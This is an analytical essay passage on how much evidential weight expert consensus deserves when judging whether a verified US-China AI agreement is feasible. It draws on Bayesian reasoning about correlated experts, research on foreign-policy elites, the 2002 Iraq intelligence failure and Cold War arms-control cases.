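The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the verdict is if the agreement is infeasible than if it is feasible. It is 0.95/0.70, or about 1.4, in the first calculation and 0.95/0.10, or 9.5, in the second. The odds that the agreement is infeasible start at 7 to 3, or about 2.3 to 1, and rise to about 3.2 to 1 in the first calculation and 22 to 1 in the second.

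Professionals are equally good at recognising infeasible agreements in both calculations, but they wrongly reject feasible ones more often in one than in the other. A former official who rejects nearly every proposal will be right about most of them, because most proposals fail, but each rejection provides little information about the particular proposal, and much less than an approval would. With the first set of numbers, professionals would approve 90 feasible agreements and 35 infeasible ones, so their approval would raise the estimated chance that an agreement is feasible from 30 percent to 72 percent.

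The 70 percent figure could be realistic for Chinese acceptance of inspections. A government willing to admit inspectors might publicly refuse until it is offered something in return, so American practitioners could see much the same behaviour whether or not a deal was possible. Their agreement about U.S. procedure deserves more weight, because practitioners who were wrong about it would probably have found out at work.

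The calculation above counts the professionals' shared verdict once. If a designer interviewed 20 of them and treated their rejections as independent, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, the estimate would fall from 30 percent to 0.1 percent. Counting the 20 as 1.9 experts, for an r of 0.5, lowers it only to about 19 percent. This second result is approximate because the formula for the effective number of experts applies to averages of numerical estimates.

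In *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (2012), independent experts each keep the full weight they would have alone, while perfectly correlated experts share one expert's weight. For experts who are partly correlated, Trick, Jäkel and Rothkopf (2026), in *Bayesian combination of correlated subjective probability estimates*, built a model that accounts for forecasters' skill and the difficulty of the question. An earlier model had assumed independence, although forecasters' estimates are usually correlated.

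### When disagreement is better evidence

Complete agreement can be weaker evidence than a divided vote. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with a police line-up. In a fair line-up, witnesses pick out a guilty suspect 52 percent of the time and an innocent one 13 percent of the time. One line-up in a hundred is badly run, and witnesses then pick the suspect 90 percent of the time regardless of guilt. Starting from even odds, if three witnesses all identify the suspect, the probability of guilt rises to about 94 percent. If ten all do, it is only about 59 percent, because ten witnesses would be very unlikely to agree in a fair line-up, even if the suspect were guilty.

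The same reasoning applies to ten practitioners. In this example, whose numbers are invented, each would normally reject an infeasible agreement 75 percent of the time and a feasible one 40 percent of the time, independently of the others. But there is a 10 percent chance that they all share an assumption, in which case each is 97 percent likely to reject the agreement whether or not it is feasible. The designer again starts at 30 percent.

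| Result of asking ten practitioners | Chance that the agreement is feasible |
|---|---|
| Seven reject it, three do not | 7% |
| All ten reject it | 20% |
| All ten reject it, and a shared assumption is impossible | 0.1% |

The three dissenters make the other seven more believable, because a seven-to-three split would almost never occur if everyone shared the assumption. The split is therefore good evidence that the practitioners were judging this particular agreement. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) finds a similar effect in committees that approve or reject proposals. When members' errors are more correlated for bad proposals than for good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a proposal is good.

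Some dissent is normal even in an excellent group. Twenty independent people who are each right 90 percent of the time would all be right only 12 percent of the time. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, calculate that such a group would have at least two people on each side about 61 percent of the time, although its majority would be right more than 99.999 percent of the time. They propose treating a "dissent deficit", meaning fewer splits than independent judges would produce, as a sign of dependence. The comparison has to account for how easy the questions are. If 20 former officials all agree that a treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the senators present, the ease of the question explains it, but ease is a less plausible explanation if they all agree about what Beijing would accept in 2035.

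A split can also be a reason for doubt. In one of Sasahara and colleagues' examples, 14 independent advisers are each right 70 percent of the time. Their majority has a 94 percent chance of being right before anyone sees the votes, but an 85 percent chance after a vote of eight to six. So although dissent reassures a designer that the advisers are independent, a narrow margin makes their verdict less certain. To weigh the two, the designer needs to know how many people disagreed, and an informal consensus usually doesn't include a count.

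### Working with guessed numbers

One objection is that r and the likelihoods are matters of judgement, so the arithmetic may only make a guess look precise. Estimating them from data can also go wrong. *A Heuristic for Combining Correlated Experts When There Are Few Data* observes that simple methods, which treat forecasters as independent or equally skilled, often do well when there is little history to learn from. One explanation is that estimating skill and correlation introduces its own errors. This is a good argument for combining practitioners' estimates with a plain average, but it does not justify the confidence that 20 independent opinions would deserve.

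Trying a range of guesses shows which ones matter. In this table, professionals still reject 95 percent of infeasible agreements, but the share of feasible agreements they reject and the designer's starting estimate both vary.

| Share of feasible agreements that professionals would reject | Starting at 10% | Starting at 30% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 29% | 49% |
| 70% | 8% | 24% | 42% |
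| 50% | 6% | 18% | 34% |
| 30% | 3% | 12% | 24% |
| 10% | 1% | 4% | 10% |

The result depends heavily on the starting estimate and on the share of feasible agreements that professionals would reject. The 95 percent figure has little effect. With a starting estimate of 30 percent and the 70 percent figure unchanged, replacing it with any value from 85 to 100 percent gives a result between 23 and 26 percent.

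The choice of r matters too. For the same 20 interviews, each with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, an r of 0.1 lowers the estimate from 30 percent to about 5 percent, while an r of 0.67 lowers it only to about 22 percent. That difference could change a decision, but any estimate in that range is at least fifty times the 0.1 percent that a designer would get by treating the interviews as independent.

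By the same calculation, the professionals' shared verdict alone should lower a designer's estimate of the chance that a proposal is feasible from 30 percent to below 5 only if the designer believes the professionals would reject fewer than about 12 percent of feasible agreements. If the designer thinks they would reject between 50 and 90 percent, the estimate should end up between 18 and 29 percent, which is too high to drop a valuable proposal on that verdict alone.

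Designers can learn something about that share by asking practitioners. They could ask a former official what Beijing would have to do, short of signing, before the official would call an inspection agreement feasible. If the official names a specific step, such as letting foreign experts into one data centre, the verdict rests partly on Beijing not having taken it. Designers can then judge how likely Beijing would be to take that step if it were willing to sign. An official who can't name a step would probably have given the same verdict whether or not Beijing was willing to sign, so that verdict should change the designers' estimate very little.

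## Whether the agreement reflects evidence or a shared background

If an official would call an inspection agreement infeasible whatever Beijing did, the opinion must come from something other than Beijing's behaviour. Colleagues may share it because they were hired through the same process, read the same briefings or learned which opinions damage a career. Any of these can make their errors more alike, which lowers the effective number of experts. But people who have all seen good evidence also agree, so designers need some way to tell whether agreement comes from evidence or from a shared background.

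### Who gets hired and who stays

Patrick Porter's well-known *Why U.S. Grand Strategy has not Changed* (2018) argues that habit holds Washington's consensus together. For about six decades the United States has pursued "primacy": staying militarily dominant, protecting allies, stopping the spread of nuclear weapons and keeping markets open on American terms. In his Belfer Center summary, *How the U.S. Foreign Policy Establishment Constrains American Grand Strategy*, Porter writes that officials debate how to pursue primacy but not whether to. They move between government, think tanks, universities and company boards, and dismiss alternatives as foolish or isolationist. A president who wants change has a staffing problem, because experienced appointees will mostly defend the existing strategy and outsiders may be inept.

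Selection of this kind can produce a consensus by itself. Suppose half the people starting careers in foreign policy think Washington could reach a verified AI agreement with Beijing, and the other half doubt it. If the believers are half as likely as the sceptics to get each of three promotions, sceptics will make up 89 percent of those at the top, even if nobody has changed their mind or learned anything about China.

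Experience could produce the same 89 percent, if many people who believed in negotiating with Beijing tried it and gave up hope. A single survey can't separate the two explanations, but surveying the same people at the start of their careers and again ten years later could. Some offices may also attract more optimists, since people who think arms control is hopeless probably don't apply to work on it.

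Other critics agree with Porter. The political scientist Christopher Layne describes how the establishment recruits its members and decides which ideas are open to debate, and concludes that its outlook makes a peaceful accommodation of China's rise unlikely. Fettweis (2023) identifies six core beliefs that underlie U.S. behaviour and that the security community typically accepts uncritically. But all three critics doubt that the prevailing strategy is wise, so their agreement may also stem partly from a shared outlook.

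Brands, Feaver and Inboden (2020) argue in *In defense of the blob* that the foreign policy establishment, which an Obama adviser called "the Blob", is more open-minded and accountable than critics allow. They also argue that its successes, though less noticed, outweigh its well-known failures. All three have taught and served in government. Responsible Statecraft's *'The Blob' strikes back, and misses* (2020) accuses them of treating any challenge to the establishment as hostility to expertise. Feaver and Brands had earlier replied to Porter in *Correspondence* (2019).

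Porter's evidence doesn't settle the argument. A strategy might last sixty years because nobody questions it or because it keeps working, and Porter's two case studies, Bill Clinton's presidency and Donald Trump's first eighteen months, both concern presidents who kept it. Clinton's administration enlarged NATO after what Porter calls a perfunctory debate, which suggests habit. But the establishment can change its mind. Most of it favoured engagement with China in the 2000s, and by 2020 leaders of both parties favoured competition. Still, a change by nearly everyone within a few years could come from a common influence as easily as from many separate reassessments.

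### How much of the outlook comes from expertise

If practitioners' opinions came mainly from what they had learned at work, those opinions should differ from the opinions of other people with similar backgrounds. Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, tested this in *Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (2022), using 12 waves of surveys of foreign policy leaders and the American public between 1975 and 2018. The correlation between the two groups' answers ranged from a low of 0.38 in 2016 to a high of 0.80 in 1986. After he adjusted for demographic differences, it ranged from 0.76 to 0.90. Much of the gap between leaders and the public therefore came from demographic differences rather than the leaders' expertise.

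Marginal Revolution's *Are the elites worse than you think?* (2020) takes this to mean that elites argue from the biases of their class and demographic group. That goes further than the evidence, because the surveys measured attitudes. A former official's preference for a strong NATO may depend heavily on education and age, but their knowledge of how the Senate handles a treaty does not. A claim about whether a treaty is feasible can combine preference and knowledge, and a preference is easy to mistake for a forecast, especially when the speaker would dislike the treaty.

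Kertzer also combined earlier experiments in which researchers had given the same treatment, such as an extra fact about a crisis, to political elites and to ordinary people. After a correction for multiple testing, the two groups' reactions differed significantly in only 19 of 162 comparisons, about 12 percent. Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of “Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior” by Joshua Kertzer*, confirmed the general pattern but found that few of the treatments had a significant effect on either group, so similar reactions don't necessarily mean that the groups think alike. After they excluded 23 comparisons that were placebos, not really political or otherwise unsuitable, only 28 treatments significantly affected the public and 30 significantly affected the elites.

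Of the 30 treatments that moved elites, 63 percent had a significantly different effect on the public. That probably overstates the real gap, because selecting treatments that moved elites strongly also selects for chance differences. Guntermann and Lenz found firmer evidence that elite and public attitudes are linked, with a correlation of 0.87 in the groups that received no treatment. These results give a designer good reason to suspect that practitioners' preferences reflect their background, but weaker grounds for thinking that they reason about new information as everyone else does.

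### What a career rewards

Several former officials have said that incentives shape opinion in Washington. Porter quotes Leslie Gelb, a former assistant secretary of state, on "the disposition and incentives to support wars to retain political and professional credibility." Derek Chollet, who served in the Pentagon, described an "ecosystem" that encourages arguments for activism and penalises arguments for restraint. Their testimony concerns military force, but officials face similarly lopsided incentives on AI treaties. An official who proposes a treaty that Beijing then breaks will look naive for years, but one who never proposes a treaty that Beijing would have kept loses nothing, because nobody finds out. Erring toward pessimism in public is therefore safer for officials, whatever the evidence.

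Funding may matter as well. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay by a critic of U.S. export controls, traces the spread of the idea of controlling AI through access to computing power. Researchers interested in AI safety proposed the idea, and a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI drew attention to it. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Washington research group, was an early promoter of the view that chip restrictions could slow China. A major donor to CSET was Open Philanthropy, a foundation whose founder had also been an early funder of the AI company Anthropic. Former CSET staff then went to the White House and the Commerce Department, where, according to the essay, they drove the chip controls that began in October 2022.

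If this history is right, someone who interviewed a CSET analyst, a former White House official and a former Commerce official might hear one argument three times. That wouldn't show that the argument is wrong, or that anybody adopted it to please a donor. Foundations usually give money to people who already agree with them, so funding may mostly be another form of selection. Critics of the consensus have connections too. The essay's author had earlier written about the AI race with Alvin Graylin, the podcast guest who rejects the claim that China would keep racing if the United States slowed down. A designer who counted them as two separate dissenters would also be treating connected people as independent sources.

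Incentives can also make people hide what they think. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran calls misstating what one wants because of social pressure "preference falsification", and explains how a public consensus can hide widespread doubt and then collapse. For example, ten officials might all privately believe that an inspection deal is possible. The first will say so regardless of the others, the second will say so once one colleague has, the third once two have, and so on up to the tenth, who waits for nine. All ten end up speaking. But if the first official becomes slightly more cautious and waits for a colleague to go first, nobody speaks. A visitor would hear ten optimists in one case and none in the other, although the officials' private opinions are the same.

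No one knows how often this happens among people who work on AI policy. An outsider can't infer it from silence, since officials who see no chance of a deal are also silent about one. Informal consensus is the form of evidence most exposed to the problem, because people judge it by what others are willing to say aloud.

### What happens when they discuss it

Officials might correct each other's biases in meetings. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) tested this with three large experiments on biases that make people more inclined to conflict. These biases are reactive devaluation (thinking less of an offer because an adversary made it), intentionality bias (tending to assume that harm was deliberate), and a willingness to take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain.

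Groups showed these biases just as strongly as individuals did. Neither putting a leader in charge nor letting members decide as equals made a significant difference. Mixed groups were about as biased as groups of similar people, and slightly more likely to end in disagreement. This suggests that discussion among people with different views may not fix the problem. If every member of a working group distrusts a verification offer because it came from Beijing, they have no reason to argue about it, and their agreement will be weak evidence about the offer.

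In a later experiment, *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Kertzer and three co-authors found that groups started with higher estimates of an adversary's resolve than individuals did, and changed them less when they received new information. A committee that began 2026 convinced that China would never slow down might therefore have learned less from the year's diplomacy than its members would have alone. This is consistent with the Canadian intelligence analysts' good calibration, because managers reviewed their work, which is different from a group talking until it agrees.

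The make-up of the group also matters. *Advisers and Aggregation in Foreign Policy Decision-Making* (Jost, Kertzer and colleagues, 2024) draws on 2,685 deliberations between U.S. presidents and their advisers from 1947 to 1988. Conflictual decisions became more likely as hawks dominated the discussion more, even after accounting for the president's own views. A president's choice of advisers thus affects both what the government does and what former officials later tell researchers was possible.

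### Iraq, October 2002

The October 2002 U.S. intelligence estimate on Iraqi weapons is a well-documented case of confident agreement built on shared premises. The agencies jointly stated that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and most believed it was rebuilding its nuclear programme. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. The Senate Intelligence Committee in 2004 and a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb in 2005 examined why so many experienced people were wrong.

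The commission found that the agencies' belief in mobile biological weapons factories rested almost entirely on one Iraqi defector, codenamed Curveball, whose fabricated reports reached Washington through German intelligence. Analysts also noticed more activity at suspected chemical weapons sites, partly because American satellites had begun photographing them more often. In both cases, several agencies could sincerely agree and still provide little more evidence than one agency would have alone.

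Analysts started from the premise that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s and had lied to inspectors. Analysts had also underestimated its nuclear work before the 1991 Gulf War, and they were determined not to do so again. When they found no weapons, many took it as a sign that Iraq was hiding them, so they would have concluded that Iraq had weapons whether or not they found any. Evidence that people would interpret the same way whether or not a claim is true has a likelihood ratio of 1 for them, and no amount of it should make them more confident in the claim.

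Agencies dissented mainly where they had knowledge of their own. The Energy Department, whose specialists understood centrifuges, doubted that the aluminium tubes were for enriching uranium. The State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq had restarted a full nuclear weapons programme. No agency dissented from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but that judgement was also wrong. Counting how many agencies supported each judgement would have led a reader to trust this one more than the nuclear one.

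The Senate committee's term for this, groupthink, is too simple an explanation on its own. Neither review found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. The political scientist Robert Jervis later argued that better methods would have made the analysts less certain but probably would not have led them to conclude that Iraq had no weapons. Their premise was reasonable, but they failed to say how much of the agreement depended on it.

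Similarly, an analyst who already believes that China will race to develop AI regardless can dismiss Chinese safety rules as propaganda, and would have taken the absence of rules as proof of recklessness.

### American and Chinese experts

American practitioners differ in party, age and career, but nearly all of them look at China from the outside. The views of Chinese experts offer a partial check on whether the Americans' agreement comes from that shared position. *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance* (Wasil and Durgin, 2024) collects public statements by officials, scientists and policy experts in both countries. The table gives some of the clearest comparisons.

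| Subject | American statements | Chinese statements |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Dario Amodei of Anthropic told senators that highly autonomous systems could make catastrophic mistakes | A national standards committee told companies to watch for AI that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself |
| Dangerous content | Four senators warned about help with biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons | The same committee listed content that violates "core Socialist values" |
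| Partners | A Senate bill proposed a coalition of "like-minded countries" | The government supported discussing a new institution within the United Nations |
| Sharing technology | The bill sought to protect research and intellectual property | The government called for open-source sharing and equal access |

Experts in the United States and China worry about AI escaping human control. They differ more on the arrangements. In the American bill, "international cooperation" meant working with friendly countries, while in the Chinese initiative it meant working through the United Nations. Counting everyone who favours cooperation would hide this difference. Wasil and Durgin looked for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, and they say their selection was not systematic, so their examples don't show how common such concern is.

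*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses a more systematic method. It reviews 44 government and company documents line by line in their original languages, and finds at least moderate overlap on every major category of risk except privacy. It excludes international declarations and think-tank reports to focus on what each side tells its own people, which is less likely to be influenced by politeness towards the other side. However, about twice as many documents were Chinese as American, and much of the American material came from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump later rescinded. Two authors graded each overlap separately and resolved their differences by discussion, but they did not formally measure how often they had agreed.

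The agreement extends to some of the obstacles. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a collection of essays from Tsinghua University, argues for more cooperation. Yet Sun writes that verification problems and a lack of trust severely limit what the two countries can do about AI in strategic weapons, and considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic. Sun recommends that they deepen the principles they already share before attempting substantive military talks. American practitioners say much the same, and agreement from someone with a different government, language and career is stronger evidence than agreement from another former official in Washington.

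The agreement isn't fully independent, though. Tsinghua's centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial dialogue on AI since October 2019, so some of these experts have been discussing it with each other for years. Chinese scholars also have reasons to be careful in public. Xiao criticises Washington's talk of "winning the AI race" at length and says nothing comparable about Beijing. Xiao also observes that treating China only as a rival may produce consensus in Washington while leaving less room for cooperation on shared risks, a point that applies to this whole question.

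Each side can also misread the other in the same way. Kertzer, Brutger and Quek (2024) ran a survey experiment in the United States and China on the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look threatening to another. They found evidence of security dilemma thinking in both publics, especially among Chinese respondents. Asking people to consider the other side's perspective often made them favour escalation instead of cooperation. The participants were members of the public, not officials, but the result is a reason not to assume that a practitioner who has "thought about it from Beijing's side" has corrected for a national bias.

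### What the American public would accept

Public opinion is more mixed than practitioners suggest when they say, as they often do, that voters would not accept an international body with power over American AI. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, surveyed 2,000 U.S. adults in March and April 2025. Seventy-eight percent rated the importance of monitoring the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48 percent gave it a 10. When asked whom they would trust most to manage and operate such systems, respondents chose "none of the above" more often than any other answer. But among those who chose an arrangement, more than half picked either a multinational or a public-private partnership.

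The same people cared about competition with China, and that concern can evidently coexist with support for international oversight. Seventy-two percent rated U.S. leadership in AI at 6 or more, and the same share were that concerned about Chinese leadership. Each extra point of concern about China raised the odds of choosing the U.S. government over "none of the above" by about 14 percent but had no significant effect on choosing a multinational partnership. Each extra point for the importance of monitoring raised the odds of choosing a multinational partnership by about 23 percent.

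The survey doesn't show that Americans would back a particular treaty or that senators would vote for one. Trusting a partnership to run an AI system is different from letting foreign inspectors into a data centre. Sargent and colleagues also treat "none of the above" as having no opinion, when it could mean trusting nobody.

Still, there is good evidence that practitioners misjudge the public in a consistent direction. *Elite Misperceptions in Foreign Policy* (Kertzer et al., 2026) compared 4,852 foreign policy elites' estimates of public opinion with the answers of 13,687 Americans, on 24 questions asked between 2004 and 2024. The elites thought the public was more isolationist than it was. Across the questions, their average estimates barely correlated with actual support (0.06). In one experiment, NATO's backing raised public support for a military intervention by 19 percentage points,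 while the elites' estimates implied a rise of only 4.

Both supporters and opponents of a policy tended to make this mistake, and neither the type of elite nor the kind of experience reliably predicted who made it. People with opposite preferences could therefore agree about what the public thinks and all be wrong. Practitioners may be right that voters would reject an international AI body, but their agreement should carry very little weight, especially when a poll could test the claim.

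### Claims that make themselves true

Beliefs like these affect what governments attempt. Sobel (2001) found that worry about public opposition kept the first Bush administration from sending peacekeepers to Bosnia in 1992, although polls showed fairly high support. Since the administration never sent them, nobody learned whether the public would have accepted the deployment.

A claim that an AI treaty is impossible can work in the same way. To illustrate with invented numbers, a treaty would have a 40 percent chance of success if both governments staffed and proposed it. But because officials think it hopeless, there is only a 5 percent chance that the governments will try, which leaves a 2 percent chance that the treaty happens. An official who predicts that it won't happen will almost certainly be right and would earn an excellent Brier score. A designer who took 2 percent as the chance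 of success if the governments tried would underestimate that chance by a factor of twenty.

The absence of treaties does little to show whether the pessimists are wrong. Suppose there are ten independent proposals. If such treaties are impossible, none will come into force. If each would succeed 40 percent of the time when tried, but governments have only about a 5 percent chance of trying each one, there is still an 82 percent chance that none will. The absence of treaties is therefore only about 1.2 times as probable under the pessimistic view. Five serious attempts that all failed would be much stronger evidence. That would happen only 8 percent of the time if each had a 40 percent chance of success, so it would favour the pessimists by about 13 to 1.

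Practitioners can answer that officials' unwillingness is a political fact, and that a plan nobody will staff is not feasible. They are right for some purposes. A company deciding whether to prepare for inspections next year should use the 2 percent. A designer deciding whether to draft a treaty in case a president wants one should give more weight to the 40 percent, because the 5 percent can change quickly. Porter thinks that overturning an established strategy takes a shock large enough to discredit it and a president willing to accept the political damage. Trump's decision to open talks with Beijing on AI in 2026 shows that presidents can at least change which subjects officials work on.

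The Cairo Review describes the AI arms race as a self-fulfilling prophecy, driven by each side's fear of what would happen if the other got ahead. If Washington speeds up because its experts believe that China will never slow down, Beijing has more reason to keep going. The experts' forecast would then come true, but that wouldn't show what China would have done if the United States had offered to stop.

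### How to find out

A researcher could learn a lot by asking practitioners privately for probabilities, before they talk to each other, and comparing the answers with what the same people say on panels. Asking each of them to predict their colleagues' answers would also help. If most give a treaty a 20 percent chance but expect their colleagues to say 5, people are probably hiding their doubts about the consensus. The questions should also separate the chance that a treaty happens from the chance that it would succeed if a president proposed it and gave it staff, because the first depends partly on U.S. officials' own reluctance, which isn't evidence about Beijing.

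Each person should record what their estimate is based on and where they learned it. In 2002, such a record would have shown that the agencies' agreement about mobile biological weapons factories came from the informant known as Curveball. For AI, it might show that twenty people had each drawn on their own experience with Chinese officials, or that fifteen of them had relied on the same two reports.

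Comparisons across parties and countries would then mean more. Several foreign intelligence services also believed in 2002 that Iraq had banned weapons, so international agreement would not have exposed the mistake unless someone had checked whether the services shared sources. Agreement between parties has the same limitation, since supporters and opponents of the same policies both misjudged the public. Chinese experts would need to trust that their answers were anonymous, and that trust may be hard to establish.

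A designer would have good reason to believe former officials from both American parties and retired Chinese diplomats if they relied on different sources and all privately gave an inspection treaty less than a 5 percent chance, even with both leaders' support. If their private estimates ranged from 5 to 60 percent, the designer could stop treating the agreement heard in Washington as a forecast.

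## Whether past judgements about international agreements proved right

The best evidence on past judgements comes from U.S. intelligence forecasts of which countries would seek nuclear weapons. These were right about half the time in 1957 and 1958, and almost nine times in ten during the 1960s. There is less evidence on treaties. In two well-documented cases, experienced people correctly judged that Moscow would refuse the proposal then being discussed, but an agreement followed after the Soviet leader or the proposal changed.

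### A fair test

Past treaties can be used to support either optimism or pessimism about new ones. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Reagan's Zero Option* says arms control experts were wrong in 1981 when they called a proposed ban on a whole class of missiles unrealistic. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* relies on two failed treaties to argue that Washington should talk to Beijing about AI but sign nothing. Either piece, read alone, doesn't show much about how often pessimists are right.

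A fair test uses what people said at the time. Granieri, in *It's Only Easy in Retrospect*, writes about the same missile treaty that events which now look inevitable "were predicted by few in advance". People who doubted that a treaty would succeed may also remember having been more hopeful than they were. The test has to include proposals that failed as pessimists expected, which are harder to find because few people write their histories. Each case then belongs in one of four cells, depending on whether people expected the agreement to succeed and whether it did.

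| | The agreement came about and lasted | It did not |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals thought it feasible | Correct hope | False hope |
| Professionals thought it infeasible | Wrong rejection | Correct rejection |

An archive of cases would let a designer estimate the share of feasible agreements that professionals reject. The designer would divide the number of wrong rejections by the number of feasible agreements in the archive. One famous wrong rejection shows only that the share is above zero, and it could be 5 percent or 70 percent.

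### Ten years of nuclear estimates

Nicholas Miller's *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) comes closest to a fair test, although it concerns governments' intentions rather than treaties. Miller checked the accuracy of U.S. National Intelligence Estimates from 1957 to 1966 on other countries' interest in nuclear weapons. These estimates normally covered the next ten years, a much longer period than the Canadian forecasts that Mandel and Barnes scored. Close to 80 percent of the 199 testable judgements were right, but accuracy changed sharply over time.

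The table uses data from Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*. "Always no" means predicting in every case that the country would not seek or get nuclear weapons.

| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Testable judgements | 43 | 156 |
| Share that were right | 49% | 87% |
| Share right by saying "always no" | 58% | 64% |
| Brier score | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Brier score for always giving the base rate | 0.24 | 0.23 |

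In the early years, analysts would have been right more often if they had ignored their information and said "no" every time. Most of their mistakes were false alarms, and only six of the 14 statements they made with certainty were true. From 1960 onwards, 29 of 31 such statements were true. Their judgements had also become much more accurate than the base rate, which means they could distinguish between countries. In an estimate from 1974, 89 percent of the judgements were right, about the same as in the 1960s.

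Miller concludes that analysts became more accurate by learning from their early failures, and tests several other explanations. Presidents Kennedy and Johnson cared more than Eisenhower about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, but accuracy had already jumped by 1960, before Kennedy took office. Spy satellites began flying in mid-1959, but the estimates improved on nuclear programmes in Western Europe and Japan, and the satellites mostly photographed programmes elsewhere. New staff at the top don't explain the jump between 1958 and 1960 either, because in both years eight of the 13 members of the board that supervised the estimates had served since 1957. Nor did analysts protect their record by becoming vaguer. The 54 judgements that Miller left out, which used words like "could" or "might", were slightly more common in the 1950s.

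Learning is therefore a plausible explanation. Analysts probably learned from early signs, such as whether a government they suspected had started a weapons programme. They can't have learned by waiting for the forecasts to expire, because a ten-year forecast from 1957 still had seven years to run in 1960.

The 199 judgements also provide less evidence than 199 independent ones would. Eight countries account for 119 of them, including 20 each for West Germany and Japan, and analysts who misread a government in one estimate could easily repeat the mistake in the next. Miller found that analysts' reasoning about West Germany in the 1960s was mostly sound, though they probably gave too much weight to treaty restrictions and at first overlooked American opposition to a German bomb.

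This is a reason to trust practitioners who work in a formal process and return to the same questions every year or two, but it gives less reason to trust first attempts. American forecasts about AI agreements do not build on a comparable series of earlier forecasts, so they may be more like the estimates of 1957 than those of 1966.

### Kennedy's warning

People often cite President Kennedy's fears about nuclear proliferation as an example of expert pessimism that proved wrong. At a press conference on 21 March 1963 (*The President's News Conference*, 1963), he said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. Only China had openly joined the four by 1970. India tested a device in 1974, and Israel probably had weapons too.

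But Kennedy's numbers applied only "unless we are successful" in negotiating a ban on nuclear tests, and "may be" gives no probability. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed on a partial ban that summer, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty followed in 1968. Nobody can tell from the outcome whether Kennedy was too pessimistic or the policies worked. The U.S. government's Committee on Nuclear Proliferation later reported that a major American effort had "promise of success" in halting or slowing the spread, which is consistent with Kennedy's warning about what might happen if the test-ban negotiations failed.

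A warning can turn out wrong because people acted on it, just as a claim that a treaty is impossible can be self-fulfilling. Of the testable judgements in the estimates from the same year, 85 percent were correct. Those estimates are a better guide to what U.S. professionals knew than the president's best-remembered remark.

### The zero option

In the 1970s the Soviet Union deployed hundreds of intermediate-range missiles against Western Europe, and in 1979 NATO planned to base 572 of its own there. On 18 November 1981, President Reagan offered to cancel NATO's missiles if the Soviet Union removed its own, a proposal known as the "zero option". Eight days earlier, the CIA memorandum *National Security Council Meeting on TNF* (1981) had listed how to handle a zero-level proposal as one of two issues the government still had to settle.

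Many professionals considered the offer hopeless. In ADST's oral history *Paul Nitze and a Walk in the Woods* (2016), a participant recalls that people saw it as "impossible and ridiculous", and even as an attempt to sabotage the talks. That recollection dates from long afterwards, but Time's *Playing Nuclear Poker*, from early 1983, similarly said there was "no way that Moscow would agree". It reasoned that the Soviet military had spent billions of roubles on its new missiles, and in exchange for dismantling them would get only the cancellation of American missiles that protests in Western Europe might block anyway. Yuri Andropov, the new Soviet leader, had already called the offer one-sided.

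Richard Perle, the Pentagon official who championed the zero option, believed that having no agreement was better than having a bad one. He opposed a compromise worked out by the American and Soviet negotiators, Paul Nitze and Yuli Kvitsinsky, and both governments rejected it. The zero option, which eventually succeeded, therefore came from someone in no hurry for a treaty. Officials who wanted one quickly might have dropped it as unrealistic.

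NATO began to deploy its missiles in late 1983, and Mikhail Gorbachev took power in 1985. According to Brookings' *U.S.-Russia arms control was possible once*, Gorbachev adopted Reagan's zero option within a year and later extended it to the whole world. The 1986 Reykjavik summit added shorter-range missiles to the negotiations, according to *Milestones*, a State Department history. Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in December 1987, and the two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles in three years.

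The sceptics were right about the next few years. According to a 2016 Brookings history of the negotiations, the treaty was not achievable in 1981–83 but became possible in 1985–87. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, NATO's deployment made the Soviets give in. The deployment gave the Soviets something to gain from a deal, but they held out for about two more years and then changed course under a new leader, so the deployment was probably not enough by itself.

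Sceptics were wrong only if they meant that Moscow would never agree. In November 1981, the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, was 74 and in poor health, so anyone estimating the chance of a zero agreement by 1988 should have allowed for a successor with different views. Likewise, a practitioner who says that Beijing will never accept inspections of its data centres should specify which years and which leaders that forecast covers.

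### Inspections and the test ban

In the case of the test ban, the terms changed rather than the leader. The United States and the Soviet Union had argued for years about how to check for secret nuclear tests. In March 1963, Kennedy told reporters that the Soviets had accepted inspections in principle but wanted three where the United States wanted seven, and that hopes of a treaty were "somewhat dimmed". The Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote in a memorandum to Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara that the Soviets clearly would not agree to a ban with the essential guarantees of verification and inspection.

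They were right about that ban. But by Kennedy's news conference on 12 September, more than 90 governments had signed a different one. It did not cover underground tests, which were the hardest for other countries to detect, so it needed no inspectors.

The Joint Chiefs had made a precise claim about one design. Someone who remembered it as "the Soviets won't agree to a test ban" would have been proved wrong within months. An official who tells the designer of an AI agreement that China would refuse foreign inspectors may also be right, and the designer should then ask what an agreement could cover without them.

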